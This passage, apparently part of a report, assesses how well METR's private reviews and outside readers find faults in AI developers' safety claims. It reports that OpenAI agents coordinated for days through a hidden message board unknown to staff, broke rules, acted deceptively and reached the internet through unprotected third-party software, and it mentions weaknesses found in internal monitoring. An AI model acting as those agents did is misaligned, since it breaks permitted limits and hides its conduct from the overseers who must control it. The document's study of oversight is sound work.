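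The July attack partly supports the warning. Hundreds of agents coordinated for days without the responsible people at OpenAI understanding what was happening. It wasn't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, and many of them stopped when their runs ended on 12 July. But METR had found that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks, and the ExploitGym agents did both.

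A review can quickly go out of date. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March. Agents at OpenAI left their first notes for one another on 12 May, and METR published its report a week later. The report could be accurate about March and still omit a practice that had begun the week before publication. A continuous assessment might have caught the message board in May, but only if OpenAI had let the evaluators see the research environment where it appeared.

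Each company received a private report on its own results. In the public version, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which had the weakest safeguards. This probably made it easier to persuade four competitors to take part. But it also left customers without the information they would most want when choosing between the companies, and put little public pressure on the weakest one to improve.

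METR carried out a second exercise from August to October. That autumn, it estimated that Anthropic's pace of development had roughly doubled in a year. The estimate shows that private reviews can find facts, besides faults and false claims, that people would want to know when judging whether a developer's safeguards will remain adequate.

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. It disagreed most clearly in May 2026, when it criticized the section on automated research. A careful reader of the public text could have made some of the same criticisms, but METR could also examine passages Anthropic had removed and consider whether they answered the objections.

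A review can be more useful before a developer has finished its work. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further for harmful purposes, and the developer can't take it back. OpenAI therefore did this kind of training itself to see whether a malicious user could push the model past the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the method and results and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group.

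At that stage OpenAI could still improve its experiments, whereas criticism after the release would have come too late to affect the decision. But OpenAI kept the review narrow by setting guidelines on which recommendations METR could make, and METR needed the company's approval to publish its summary. The number of recommendations is weak evidence of how serious the problems were.

METR also found previously unknown vulnerabilities when it reviewed internal monitoring at Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI. OpenAI's embedded assessments had only begun by early December 2026, so they can't yet add to this record.

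### What outside readers have found

Readers without special access have also found faults in developers' safety claims, usually by comparing published documents. For example, SaferAI's researchers checked Grok 4's results against the thresholds in xAI's abandoned draft framework.

Public evidence can also expose weaknesses in a private review. Bak-Coleman's criticism of the AEF-1 checklist rested partly on METR's own disclosures. METR deserves credit for making them, but an outside reader had to point out the gap.

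Accounts of the Hugging Face incident improved after publication. Early descriptions suggested that the agents had broken into Modal, a cloud computing company. Forlini reports that Hugging Face updated its account to explain that Modal's infrastructure was intact and that the agents had used an unprotected application belonging to a Modal customer. In the same week, OpenAI named Artifactory as the software through which the agents had reached the internet, a detail missing from Hugging Face's account. Other companies that run Artifactory then knew to check it.

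Outsiders can check a model more thoroughly when its parameters are published, because they can run it themselves, as METR did in 2025 with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. But they can't use the parameters to check the company's practices, such as how it monitors its agents or handles an incident.

These cases suggest that public readers are good at noticing broken promises, contradictions and missing explanations, but in none of the cases did they find a fault as well hidden as OpenAI's message board. Before July, outsiders had no document that mentioned the board, and studying the models OpenAI sells would not have revealed what agents were doing on the company's research network.

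### Why the successes can't simply be counted

Counting the known faults that each has found is not a reliable way to compare the channels, because private reviewers' findings, unlike public readers', become public only if someone publishes them. Some of the private channel's best work may have been finding faults that developers then quietly repaired.

Suppose private reviewers find a serious fault in 12 of 20 reviews, but the public hears about only six. Outside readers find serious faults in 12 of 200 published documents. Newspapers would report twice as many successes for public disclosure, even though the private reviewers found a fault in 60% of their reviews and the outside readers in only 6% of the documents.

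The 60% figure could also be misleading. Developers might invite reviewers mainly when they already suspect a problem, which would make the reviewers look better at finding faults than they are. Or they might offer only their best systems, which would make the reviewers look worse than they are. Outside readers are selective too, and tend to examine famous companies and models that have already caused trouble.

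Failures of private review are even harder to count, because the public may never learn of a fault that a reviewer missed. While Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractor platforms, METR published two reviews of the company's reports on sabotage. Those reviews concerned a different danger, so METR can't fairly be said to have missed the problem. But someone who knew only that outsiders were reviewing Anthropic's risk reports might have been more reassured than the reviews justified.

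An investigation can also miss a serious fault because the agreed questions don't cover it. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack, none of which covered the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. A tally of findings would therefore show that METR and Redwood found nothing wrong with OpenAI's response to the June alert, even though they had no opportunity to judge it. The public learned about the failure in OpenAI's response because OpenAI disclosed it.

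Developers and evaluators could make the record easier to interpret by announcing each review when it starts, with its scope and expected reporting date. Outsiders could then see when a review was never reported, and could count the reviews that found nothing as well as those that found a fault. They still wouldn't know how many faults a reviewer had missed, but an evaluator could estimate this by having a second team independently examine part of the same material. METR's investigators did something similar when they used a random sample of messages to find out how much their first set of transcripts had left out.
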